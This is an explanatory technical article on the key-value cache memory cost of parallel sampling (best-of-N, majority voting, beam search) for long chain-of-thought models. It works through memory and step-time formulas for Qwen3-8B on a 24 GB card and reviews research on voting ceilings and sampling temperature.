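# Memory cost of parallel sampling in long chain-of-thought models: the key-value cache and the best-of-N budget

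## Parallel sampling and the key-value cache

Parallel sampling means running a language model several times on the same question and combining the results into one answer. Each run is a *sample*, and the text it produces, most of it reasoning, is a *trace*. The alternative is to let a single run reason for longer. Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, treat the number of traces and their maximum length as two settings of one token budget. Memory use rises in proportion to both because the key-value (KV) cache stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished trace. A large cache costs money on a rented cluster, and on a single graphics card (GPU) it usually determines how many samples can run together.

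### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen's model card lists 8.2 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same in use.

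Like almost all competing models, Qwen3-8B is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It has a stack of 36 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer revises. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question gives a different trace each time.

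Attention works as follows. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position *t*, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including *t*, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

output(*t*) = Σ *a*(*t*,*j*) · value(*j*), summed over all *j* ≤ *t*

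where *a*(*t*,*j*) is proportional to exp(query(*t*) · key(*j*) / √*d*) and *d* is the length of a key. A layer carries out this calculation many times side by side, with different matrices producing the queries, keys and values. Each of these parallel calculations is an attention head.

The condition *j* ≤ *t* matters most for memory. No token draws on tokens that come after it.

### Why a transformer stores keys and values

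Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, uses a chatbot reply whose first three tokens are "Good", "question" and "to". At each step the model needs the following:

1. For "Good", the keys and values of the prompt.
2. For "question", the keys and values of the prompt and of "Good".
3. For "to", the keys and values of the prompt, of "Good" and of "question".

Each new line adds one entry to the list and leaves the old entries unchanged. "Good" has the same key and value in step 3 as in step 2, since these depend only on "Good" and the text before it. So the software computes each key and value once, keeps them in GPU memory and reads them back at every later step. It doesn't need to keep the queries, because the query of "Good" is used only to produce "question" and not in any later step.

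A key-value cache greatly reduces the computation needed for long texts. With a prompt of 200 tokens and a trace of 30,000, a model without a cache would have to process 200 tokens to produce the first new one, 201 for the second, and so on, for a total of about 456 million token computations. With a cache, it processes roughly 30,200. Long traces are therefore run with a cache, and the practical choice is how much memory to give it.

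Above the first layer, a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, which introduced the vLLM inference engine, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that the same token has different cache entries at different positions. After two samples diverge, neither can use the other's entry for a word such as "therefore", even if the word appears in both.

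### Prefill and decoding

A run has two phases. In *prefill*, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the GPU can process them together in large matrix multiplications, which it does efficiently. In *decoding*, the model generates the trace one token at a time, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic, while decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from its memory, because each new token requires a pass over all the weights and the whole cache. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, and found that the system spent more than 99% of its time decoding on reasoning workloads. Two of the paper's four authors work for Micron, which makes memory chips, but their account of decoding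 agrees with other accounts. By its peak figures, an H200 can carry out hundreds of arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Decoding a single trace requires only about one arithmetic operation per byte of weights, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

That idle capacity makes parallel sampling attractive. If eight samples decode together, one pass over the weights serves all eight, and the step takes little longer than for one. The advantage shrinks as traces lengthen, because each step must also read a separate cache for every sample. For a 7-billion-parameter model running 256 sequences of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Łańcucki and colleagues put the share of time spent reading the cache at over 80%.

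### Long reasoning reverses the usual proportions

Much of the early work on the KV cache focused on tasks with long inputs, where a user supplies a report or a code base and the model returns a few paragraphs. In these cases, the prompt fills most of the cache, and its length is known before decoding starts.

With reasoning models, by contrast, the response is much longer than the prompt. In 100,000 items from Meta's Natural Reasoning dataset, Arif and colleagues found that 77% of the prompts had between 50 and 150 tokens, while 45% of the responses ran past 5,000. They put a standard chat reply at around 500 tokens. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Random Attention* that a 200-token mathematics question can lead to more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Programming problems have longer prompts, averaging 557 tokens in the benchmark they used. *ZoomR* (2026), a paper on retrieval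 from the cache, defines its task as one in which the generated length far exceeds the prompt length.

With a 200-token prompt and a 30,000-token trace, the prompt accounts for less than 1% of the final cache. In 2023, when outputs were shorter, Kwon and colleagues found a share of 12% in an experiment with several samples per prompt. Storing the prompt once for all samples therefore saves proportionally less than it used to. Methods that compress a fixed document before decoding begins also leave most of the cache uncompressed, because it now comes mostly from the model's own output. In the words of *AbridgeKV* (2026), the cache "grows with exactly the test-time compute being spent".

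It also makes planning harder, because a trace's length, unlike a prompt's, is unknown until the trace ends. Eight samples may fit in memory after a minute of generation but not after ten.

### Grouped-query attention

In the original transformer, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. This is equivalent to the original design when there are as many groups as query heads, and to multi-query attention, a more drastic scheme from 2019, when there is only one group.

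The cache holds only keys and values, so a model can shrink it by using fewer key-value heads while keeping all its query heads, each with its own pattern of attention weights. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each stored key-value pair. Across its 36 layers, it stores 36 × 8 = 288 keys and 288 values per token, compared with 1,152 of each without this sharing. This reduces both the cache and the data that attention reads at each step to a quarter of their size. The other dense Qwen3 models also have 8 key-value heads, so the reduction ranges from twofold in the smallest model, with 16 query heads, to eightfold in the 32-billion-parameter model, with 64.

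Grouped-query attention lost little quality when Ainslie and colleagues converted a large T5 model, an older Google design, and gave it a short period of extra training. With 8 groups, the average score over seven tasks was 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds but scored 46.6. The tasks were summarisation, translation and question answering, with outputs of at most 512 tokens, and the team warned that quality is hard to judge on longer text, so the result is weak evidence about 30,000 tokens of mathematics.

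Users mostly don't have to choose grouping themselves, because it comes with the model. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, have adopted it, according to *PeekKV* (2026), so its memory saving is already in place before any other method is applied. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys several designs that go further and replace the growing list of entries with a fixed-size state, but the model can then no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly.

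### Turning many samples into one answer

*Best-of-N* generates N samples and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. The verifier may be a program, such as a set of unit tests, or a second neural network trained to judge solutions.

*Majority voting* also generates N samples, but takes the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single answer. The method needs no verifier or extra training, but it only works when a program can compare the answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It therefore does not apply directly to essays or code.

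Both rules leave the samples alone until they have finished. *Beam search* intervenes earlier. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it with a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, it goes like this:

1. Generate 16 versions of the first step.
2. Score all 16.
3. Keep the best 4 and delete the rest.
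4. Generate 4 continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 again, and return to the scoring.

At the end, a form of best-of-N picks among the 16 complete solutions that remain. Long traces seldom divide into neat steps, so *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to blocks of tokens. In beam search, deleted candidates release their cache, and continuations of the same survivor share all their earlier text. Snell and colleagues found that beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones, probably because a longer search finds more candidates that the verifier overrates.

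For the same N, best-of-N and majority voting use the same amount of cache, because they generate the same traces and differ only in how they choose an answer afterwards. Best-of-N also needs a verifier, which can take up additional memory. Unit tests need no GPU memory, but a neural verifier needs room for its weights and for its own cache while it reads a 30,000-token trace. On a small card, that can take the space of several samples. In best-of-N, the verifier runs only after the traces are complete, so the user can unload the generating model and load the verifier in its place. In beam search, the two models alternate throughout, so both have to stay in memory or be swapped at every step.

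Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, recommend budgeting verifier calls separately from samples. They also warn that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that a flawed scorer rates highly. Łańcucki and colleagues cite comparisons in which majority voting was competitive with methods guided by a process reward model. That is a good reason to try voting first when memory is short and the answers can be tallied.

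### One copy of the weights, one cache per sample

During decoding, GPU memory mainly holds the model's weights and the key-value cache. All samples share one copy of the weights, so each additional sample adds only its own cache for the tokens after the prompt. The size of that cache depends on the length of the sample's trace and on the model's number of layers and key-value heads. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model took up about 65% of the memory on a 40 GB card, leaving close to 30% for the cache and a small remainder for temporary data.

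N can be larger than the number of samples that fit in memory at once. When a trace ends, the engine can free its cache and keep only the text, which takes about a hundred kilobytes for 30,000 tokens. A card with room for eight samples can therefore produce 64 in eight rounds. But each round has to read the weights again, so this takes longer than running all 64 at once on a card with enough memory.

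## Calculating how many samples fit and how fast they run

Two short formulas cover most of the planning. One gives the number of samples that fit in memory, and the other gives the minimum time for a decoding step. Both start from the cache size per token and use only figures from the model card and the device's specifications.

### Bytes per token

For every token, each layer stores one key and one value per key-value head. Each token therefore adds

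c = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

to the cache, where the 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, and Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, both use this formula. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally stores each number in 2 bytes (16 bits):

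c = 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

The cache reaches 4.8 GB at 32,768 tokens, the longest context Qwen lists as native for the model. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) points out that four such caches take up more memory than the model's 16-bit weights.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to cache size. In Singh's comparison, Llama-2-13B, an older model without grouped-query attention, needs 0.82 MB per token, while Llama-3-70B, with more than five times the parameters, needs 0.33 MB. DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, needs 0.07 MB.

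Published figures mix two units. A decimal gigabyte (GB) is 10⁹ bytes, and a binary gigabyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more. A "24 GB" graphics card has 24 GiB. Download sizes and memory bandwidths are decimal, so Qwen's 16-bit files for Qwen3-8B, which total 16.4 GB, occupy 15.3 GiB on the card. Kim and colleagues label everything GB, but their table of model sizes is in binary units and the 4.42 GB cache in their introduction, for a 30,000-token trace, is in decimal units. The figures below use GiB for data that has to fit in memory and GB for data the processor has to read.

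### The running example: Qwen3-8B on a 24 GB card

The number of full-length samples that fit is

N_max = floor((memory − weights − overhead − c × prompt) / (c × trace length))

where "floor" means rounding down. The prompt counts once because all samples can share its cache. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) uses essentially the same division to work out how many requests a server GPU can hold.

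The running example from here on is Qwen3-8B on a 24 GB card, with a 200-token prompt, traces of up to 30,000 tokens and 1.5 GiB set aside for overhead. One full trace takes 4.12 GiB and the prompt 0.03 GiB. With the weights stored at three different precisions, the formula gives:

- 16-bit weights: (24 − 15.26 − 1.5 − 0.03) / 4.12 = 1.75, so 1 sample fits.
- 8-bit weights: (24 − 8.94 − 1.5 − 0.03) / 4.12 = 3.28, so 3 samples fit.
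- 4-bit weights: (24 − 5.68 − 1.5 − 0.03) / 4.12 = 4.08, so 4 samples fit.

Mixing GB and GiB would change the last answer. Dividing the 16.8 GiB of free memory by 4.42, the cache size per sample in GB, instead of 4.12, the size in GiB, gives 3.8, so the plan would include three samples instead of four.

The 4-bit weights take up more than a quarter of the 16-bit size because Kim and colleagues kept the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors) and the final output layer at 16 bits. Those two parts contain about 1.25 billion of the model's 8.2 billion parameters and take 2.5 GB. The other 6.95 billion take 3.5 GB at half a byte each, and the scale factors needed to decode them add 0.1 GB, for a total of 6.1 GB, or 5.7 GiB. Other 4-bit formats treat these layers differently, so it's safest to use the size of the actual file.

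The same calculation for the rest of the Qwen3 family, with Kim and colleagues' sizes in GiB, gives:

| Model | Cache per token (KiB) | Cache for 30,000 tokens | Weights at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Full traces on a 24 GB card at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 112 | 3.20 | 1.40 / 0.71 / 0.50 | 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 112 | 3.20 | 3.78 / 1.93 / 1.26 | 5 / 6 / 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 144 | 4.12 | 7.49 / 4.19 / 2.49 | 3 / 4 / 4 |
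| Qwen3-8B | 144 | 4.12 | 15.26 / 8.94 / 5.68 | 1 / 3 / 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 160 | 4.58 | 27.51 / 15.50 / 9.30 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 7.32 | 61.02 / 32.66 / 18.01 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The cache grows much more slowly than the model. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache is only 2.3 times as large. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have caches of the same size, so with 4-bit weights the 4B model fits no more full traces than the 8B model. The 32B model with 4-bit weights leaves 4.5 GiB on the card, enough for a single trace of about 18,000 tokens.

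### Overhead and engine settings

The 1.5 GiB of overhead is a low estimate. A vLLM log from June 2026, posted in the thread *Max_model_len vs GPU memory Usage* on vLLM's user forum, shows how the engine divided a smaller card's memory. The engine could use 90% of the card's 14.56 GiB, or 13.11 GiB. The weights took 6.02 GiB, temporary results took 1.26 GiB at their peak, and other data took 0.05 GiB, which left 5.78 GiB for the cache. The cache could hold 3,381 blocks of 16 tokens, or 54,096 tokens, so the log lists a maximum concurrency of 3.30 for requests of 16,384 tokens.

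vLLM now takes 92% of the card by default. On the 24 GB card that is 22.1 GiB, and overhead of 1.31 GiB, as in the log, has to come out of it. Only 3 samples then fit with 4-bit weights, and 2 with 8-bit weights. To run four, the user has to raise the fraction to about 0.98 or set the size of the cache directly in bytes, and a desktop display on the same card may already need that memory. CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up decoding, also take extra memory, according to vLLM's *Conserving Memory*. Users can limit them or turn them off at some cost in speed.

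The engine reserves its whole share of memory at startup, so monitoring tools show a full card regardless of trace length. Lowering the maximum length raises the number of samples guaranteed to fit in this memory, but doesn't free any of it.

Published measurements fit the formula reasonably well. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) ran DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an RTX 4090, a 24 GB consumer card, which could hold at most 4 samples at 8,000 tokens and 2 at 16,000. With 16-bit weights and 128 KiB of cache per token, the formula gives 7 and 3. All the batch sizes in the paper's discussion of speed are powers of two, and if the experiments tried only those, the formula's limits round down to the measured 4 and 2.

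*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's H20, a data-centre GPU with far more memory. With a full cache, both models ran out of memory at the same points, as their identical caches would suggest: 32 sequences of 32K tokens, 16 of 64K and 4 of 256K. The formula gives exactly 144 GiB of cache for each of these combinations. All three batch sizes ran at half the length, which needs 72 GiB.

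A second card can more than double the number of samples. With tensor parallelism, the engine splits the weights and every sample's cache between the cards, so the two together hold one copy of the weights. Two 24 GB cards, each with 1.5 GiB of overhead, fit 9 full traces with 4-bit weights, compared with 4 on one card. With 16-bit weights they fit 7, compared with 1. Adding more cards keeps reducing each card's share of a cache until every card holds a single key-value head, which happens at eight cards for Qwen3-8B.

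### Traces of different lengths

The calculation of N_max reserves 30,000 tokens for every sample, but most samples use fewer. Li found that Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, averaged 15,500 to 18,500 tokens under a 32K limit. An engine such as vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as a trace grows and frees them when it ends, so long traces can use the memory that short ones don't need.

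Suppose N samples start together. After *t* tokens, the total load is

load(*t*) = c × *t* × N × S(*t*)

where S(*t*) is the share of samples still running. If trace lengths are spread evenly between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, every sample is running up to *t* = 10,000, and after that S(*t*) = (30,000 − *t*) / 20,000. The product *t* × S(*t*) is largest at *t* = 15,000, when three quarters of the samples are left:

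15,000 × 0.75 = 11,250 tokens per sample started

The expected peak is therefore 11,250 tokens per sample instead of 30,000, so about 2.7 times as many samples fit. With 4-bit weights, the running example has cache space for about 122,000 tokens, enough for 10 samples instead of 4.

That figure describes an average, and ten samples are too few for an average to be reliable. If the ten lengths are independent, there is about a 31% chance that the cache never overflows. The chance is about 78% with eight samples and 92% with seven. An overflow slows the run but doesn't end it, because vLLM suspends a sample and recomputes its cache later. Under these assumptions, seven or eight samples is therefore a sensible number to plan for.

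The lengths of parallel samples aren't independent, because every sample answers the same question. On a hard question, most samples may run close to the length limit together, and then the card holds four samples, the number given by the simple formula. An average over a whole benchmark doesn't show this. A user with a mixed set of questions can reduce the problem by running samples from several questions at once.

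The calculation changes slightly when the engine starts a new sample as soon as an old one finishes. The running samples are then at different stages, and each holds on average

mean of (length²) / (2 × mean length)

tokens. The squared length appears because a long trace holds more tokens and also holds them for longer. For lengths between 10,000 and 30,000 this comes to about 10,800 tokens, so about 11 samples fit on average, again before any margin for bad luck.

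### The time for one decoding step

Because memory bandwidth limits decoding, each step takes at least

step time = (weights + all caches) / bandwidth

*Inference Arithmetic* builds its estimates of decoding speed on the same principle. The 4-bit weights are 6.1 GB in decimal units, and a sample that has written 15,000 tokens has a cache of 2.2 GB. On a card with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s:

- One sample: (6.1 + 2.2) / 1,000 = 8.3 milliseconds per step, or 120 tokens per second.
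- Four samples: (6.1 + 4 × 2.2) / 1,000 = 15 milliseconds per step, or about 268 tokens per second in total.

Four samples together therefore produce about 2.2 times as many tokens per second as one, and each runs at a little over half the speed it would have alone. (The formula slightly overstates the weights, because the model looks up single rows of its input embedding table and doesn't read all 1.2 GB of it. Without that table the gain is 2.1.)

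The gain depends heavily on how far the traces have got. It is almost 4 at the first token, 3.0 at 5,000 tokens and 1.8 at 30,000. More samples can't fully make up for this. If W is the size of the weights and k the size of one cache, N samples give a gain of

N × (W + k) / (W + N × k)

which never exceeds 1 + W/k. At 15,000 tokens the ceiling is 3.8, even on a card with unlimited memory. The caches match the weights in size when the samples have written about 41,000 tokens between them, or roughly 10,000 each for four samples.

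Because the cache grows at a steady rate, its size at the halfway point is also its average size over the full trace. Generating one 30,000-token trace takes at least 4.2 minutes. Generating four at once takes at least 7.5 minutes, compared with 16.6 minutes one after another.

The formula ignores the time spent on arithmetic, which is safe for the batch sizes a small card can hold. Singh calculates that, with 16-bit weights, a batch of about 295 would be needed to use the full arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. That figure covers only the arithmetic on the weights. The arithmetic per byte of cache doesn't grow with the batch. For Qwen3-8B it is about four operations, one for each query head that shares a key and value.

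Real systems vary a lot in how close they come to the limit. *Inference Arithmetic* puts server benchmarks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak. *ReasonAlloc* measured 39.66 tokens per second for two samples at 16,000 tokens on the RTX 4090, just over a third of the limit of about 111 that the formula gives with 16-bit weights.

A single sample with a short context can come closer to the speed the formula predicts. Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured about 0.1 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices, where the formula gives 0.078. The time per token rose by 3.1% when the input grew from 1 token to 4,000. The extra cache is about 3.3% of the size of the weights, so the formula predicts this growth well even though it underestimates the total time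 per token. For the running example, this suggests that the formula is useful for comparing plans, but a short test run is better for predicting actual minutes.

### When extra samples are nearly free

Extra samples add little time while their caches are small compared with the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Going from 1 sample to 16 with majority voting improved accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by nearly 10% and added almost no time. Going to 64 samples added slightly more time and improved accuracy only a little further.

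The model's size explains much of this result. The team put the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at 64 GB and one cache of 1,024 tokens at 0.25 GB, so about 256 such caches would equal the weights in size. In the running example, by contrast, the caches for four full traces take up nearly three times as much memory as the 4-bit weights. The experiments also stopped at 8,192 tokens. Even over that range, the extra time from parallel samples rose from 0.5% at a limit of 1,024 tokens to 2% at 8,192. The team warns of a significant rise in latency with more samples and greater length.

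The study's results still support sampling in parallel when waiting time matters. A single longer trace reached similar accuracy with about a ninth of the tokens that voting used, but it took 1.6 times as long. Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, uses the same idle arithmetic capacity. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it cut the time from 96 seconds to 56 and left accuracy at 75%. Combined with parallel samples, it took 57 seconds and reached 82.3%. But the draft model also needs memory. The one in the study had 7 billion parameters, and on a 24 GB card even a much smaller one could take the space of a sample.

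Kubwimana and Huang found a steeper curve on the Jetson, where decoding time roughly doubled between 1 sample and 64 for models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They recommend using up to 8 samples, because the extra time and energy are minimal in that range. All these outputs had 128 tokens, so the caches were tiny and most of the slowdown must have come from elsewhere, such as arithmetic. At that length, going from 1 sample to 32 raised accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. With 512 tokens, the larger models stopped improving after 4 samples.

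The same paper has a more realistic test with longer answers. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, generated 195,624 tokens for AIME 2024, an average of about 6,500 per question. This took 4,358 seconds with one question at a time and 398 seconds with a batch of 30, an 11-fold speedup. But the batch contained different questions, whose answers probably finished at very different times, and such a small model leaves most of a 64 GB machine's memory free for caches.

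The throughput benefit of larger batches can nearly disappear at greater length. For Qwen3-8B with a full cache at 16K tokens, *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* reports that total throughput stayed comparatively flat as the batch grew from 1 to 32. With each sequence's cache capped at a fixed size, throughput rose from 47 to 630 tokens per second over the same range. The step-time formula still allows about a sixfold gain with the full cache and 16-bit weights, so inefficient software is probably part of the reason throughput stayed flat.

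### Capacity and bandwidth of three devices

Unified-memory machines, in which the processor and GPU share one large pool of memory, can hold many caches for parallel sampling but usually have much lower bandwidth than a graphics card. The table compares an RTX 4090 with the Jetson AGX Orin that Kubwimana and Huang used, and includes an H100 for scale. The RTX 4090's bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s comes from ApXML's *decode phase memory bandwidth*, and the H100 figures come from Singh. The last three columns apply the formulas to Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights, assuming 1.5 GiB of overhead on each device and 15,000 tokens per sample.

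| Device | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Full traces that fit | Minimum step time with that many samples | Maximum tokens per second, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer card) | 24 GB | 1,008 | 4 | 15 ms | 270 |
| Jetson AGX Orin (unified memory) | 64 GB | 204.8 | 13 | 170 ms | 76 |
| H100 (data-centre GPU) | 80 GB | 3,350 | 17 | 13 ms | 1,300 |

The Jetson's figure of 13 samples is optimistic, because the operating system and other programs use the same memory. Even so, it holds three times as many samples as the RTX 4090, but it generates tokens at less than a third of the rate. The Jetson would need at least 85 minutes to generate thirteen traces of 30,000 tokens. The RTX 4090 would need four rounds, three with four samples and one with a single sample, but could finish in about 26 minutes.

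Dividing a device's memory capacity by its memory bandwidth gives the time needed to read the whole memory once. This is about 26 milliseconds for both the RTX 4090 and the H100, and about 335 milliseconds for the Jetson. Limited bandwidth alone cannot make a decoding step much slower than this, but steps take nearly this long when caches fill the memory. At that point the Jetson generates about three tokens per second for each sample, so a 30,000-token trace decoded at that rate throughout would take almost three hours.

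## Spending memory on a larger model, longer reasoning or more samples

The memory formula gives the number of samples that fit on a card, but not whether another sample is the best use of the space. One more full trace of Qwen3-8B needs 4.12 GiB, which could instead go toward a larger model, more precise weights or longer traces. The value of a sample depends first on how the user picks the final answer.

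### What another sample adds

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p in one sample, and a perfect verifier recognises a correct solution whenever one turns up. N independent samples then succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A majority vote depends on the wrong answers as well as on p. The table shows two extremes for a question with p = 0.3, with ties broken at random.

| How the user picks the answer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
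|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| Vote, every wrong answer different | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Vote, every wrong answer the same | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

When the model's wrong answers all differ, two correct answers are enough to win the vote, and voting over 16 samples is almost as accurate as using the verifier. When the model always makes the same mistake, adding votes lowers accuracy. In either case, voting over two samples is exactly as accurate as taking one, because the two answers either agree or tie.

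The formula applies to one question at a time. Using a benchmark's average p in it overstates *coverage*, also known as pass@N, which is the share of questions with at least one correct sample. For example, if p is 0.6 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, the average is 0.3. Using that average in the formula gives 76% coverage with four samples, but the actual coverage is 49%, and no number of samples can raise it above 50%.

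Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measure a question's hardness by the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If each sample succeeds with probability p, this number is −1 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 1/p when p is small. A question that the model solves once in 100 attempts takes about 100 samples, or 25 rounds on a card that holds four samples at a time.

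### The ceiling on voting

With enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so voting accuracy can't stay above the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They prove that on a question whose most common answer is wrong, voting accuracy falls to zero as N grows. Coverage on the same question rises to one if the model has any chance of giving the correct answer.

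They measured the gap in sets of samples that other researchers had released. One set has 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88%. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached full coverage, but voting reached only 87%, compared with 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

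The correct answer can win the vote without a majority. On MATH-500, more than half of the voting accuracy came from problems that the model solved in fewer than half of its samples. Voting succeeded on these problems because the wrong answers were scattered.

As a rule for when to stop, Bay and Yearick suggest an N on the order of the effective number of answers,

1 / Σ p(*a*)²

where p(*a*) is the share of samples that give answer *a*. Five equally common answers count as 5, and a 90:10 split between two answers counts as 1.2. The median in the MATH-500 data was about 13. These are weak models by current standards. A stronger model probably spreads its samples over fewer answers to the same problems, so its vote should settle sooner.

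When a set of questions varies in difficulty, adding samples can first raise and then lower the accuracy of voting. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses this pattern for votes that are either right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on each question in half of a set and 45% of the time on each of the rest. Accuracy is 65% with one sample and 69% with five, then falls towards 50% as more are added. It falls because accuracy on the easy half is soon close to 100% and can barely rise further, while accuracy on the hard half keeps dropping.

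Samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted runs of 50 samples by how strongly the samples agreed. In the fifth of runs with the strongest agreement, the consensus answer was correct more often than a single sample, but it was still far from always correct.

### Temperature and coverage

Temperature controls how much samples differ. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before drawing each token, so a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

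A model can solve different questions at different sampling temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at temperature 0. At the default temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-8B solved 60.0% of the AIME 2025 questions at least once. With the samples from all temperatures combined, it solved 66.7%, or two more questions out of 30. The average gain across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks was 7.3 points.

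Using every temperature also means drawing about 12 times as many samples. To check whether the extra samples explained the gain, the team drew 13,312 samples per AIME 2025 question from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature. These samples solved no more questions than 1,024 had, once the team discarded correct answers with invalid reasoning.

The evidence on individual questions is weaker. In the team's case study, the model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even at 0.7, four samples would have less than a 1% chance of including a correct one.

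Orly and colleagues measured this more finely, drawing about 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four models, including Qwen3-8B. The best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of N, but much of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each N. Wu and colleagues also found that temperature made little difference when N was small, so one sensible setting is enough for the few samples that fit on a 24 GB card.

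Both studies measured coverage. It is still unknown whether a different temperature also raises the ceiling on voting. Bay and Yearick describe an experiment to test this but have not run it.

### Independent samples or repeated revision

A user can also show the model its previous answer and ask for another, which requires only one cache at a time. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this sequential method with independent sampling on AIME 2025 and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Independent sampling did better for the same number of solutions with models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 families.

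The main cause seems to be a lack of exploration. Models reasoned much less when they could see earlier solutions, and their new solutions resembled the earlier ones more closely than independent samples resembled each other. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left Gemini's accuracy about the same, so context length was not the problem.

Revision has no memory advantage on a card with little memory either, because independent samples that run one after another also need only one cache at a time.

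### Weights against cache in "Not All Bits Are Equal"

The most direct evidence on dividing memory comes from Kim and colleagues, whose table of model sizes the previous section used. They tested more than 1,700 configurations, mainly of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and varied:

- the precision of the weights (4, 8 or 16 bits)
- the length of each trace (2,000 to 30,000 tokens)
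- the number of samples in a majority vote (up to 16)
- the method of compressing the cache, if any.

The team counted memory as the model's weights plus the key-value caches of all samples. They then looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on accuracy with the same memory or less.

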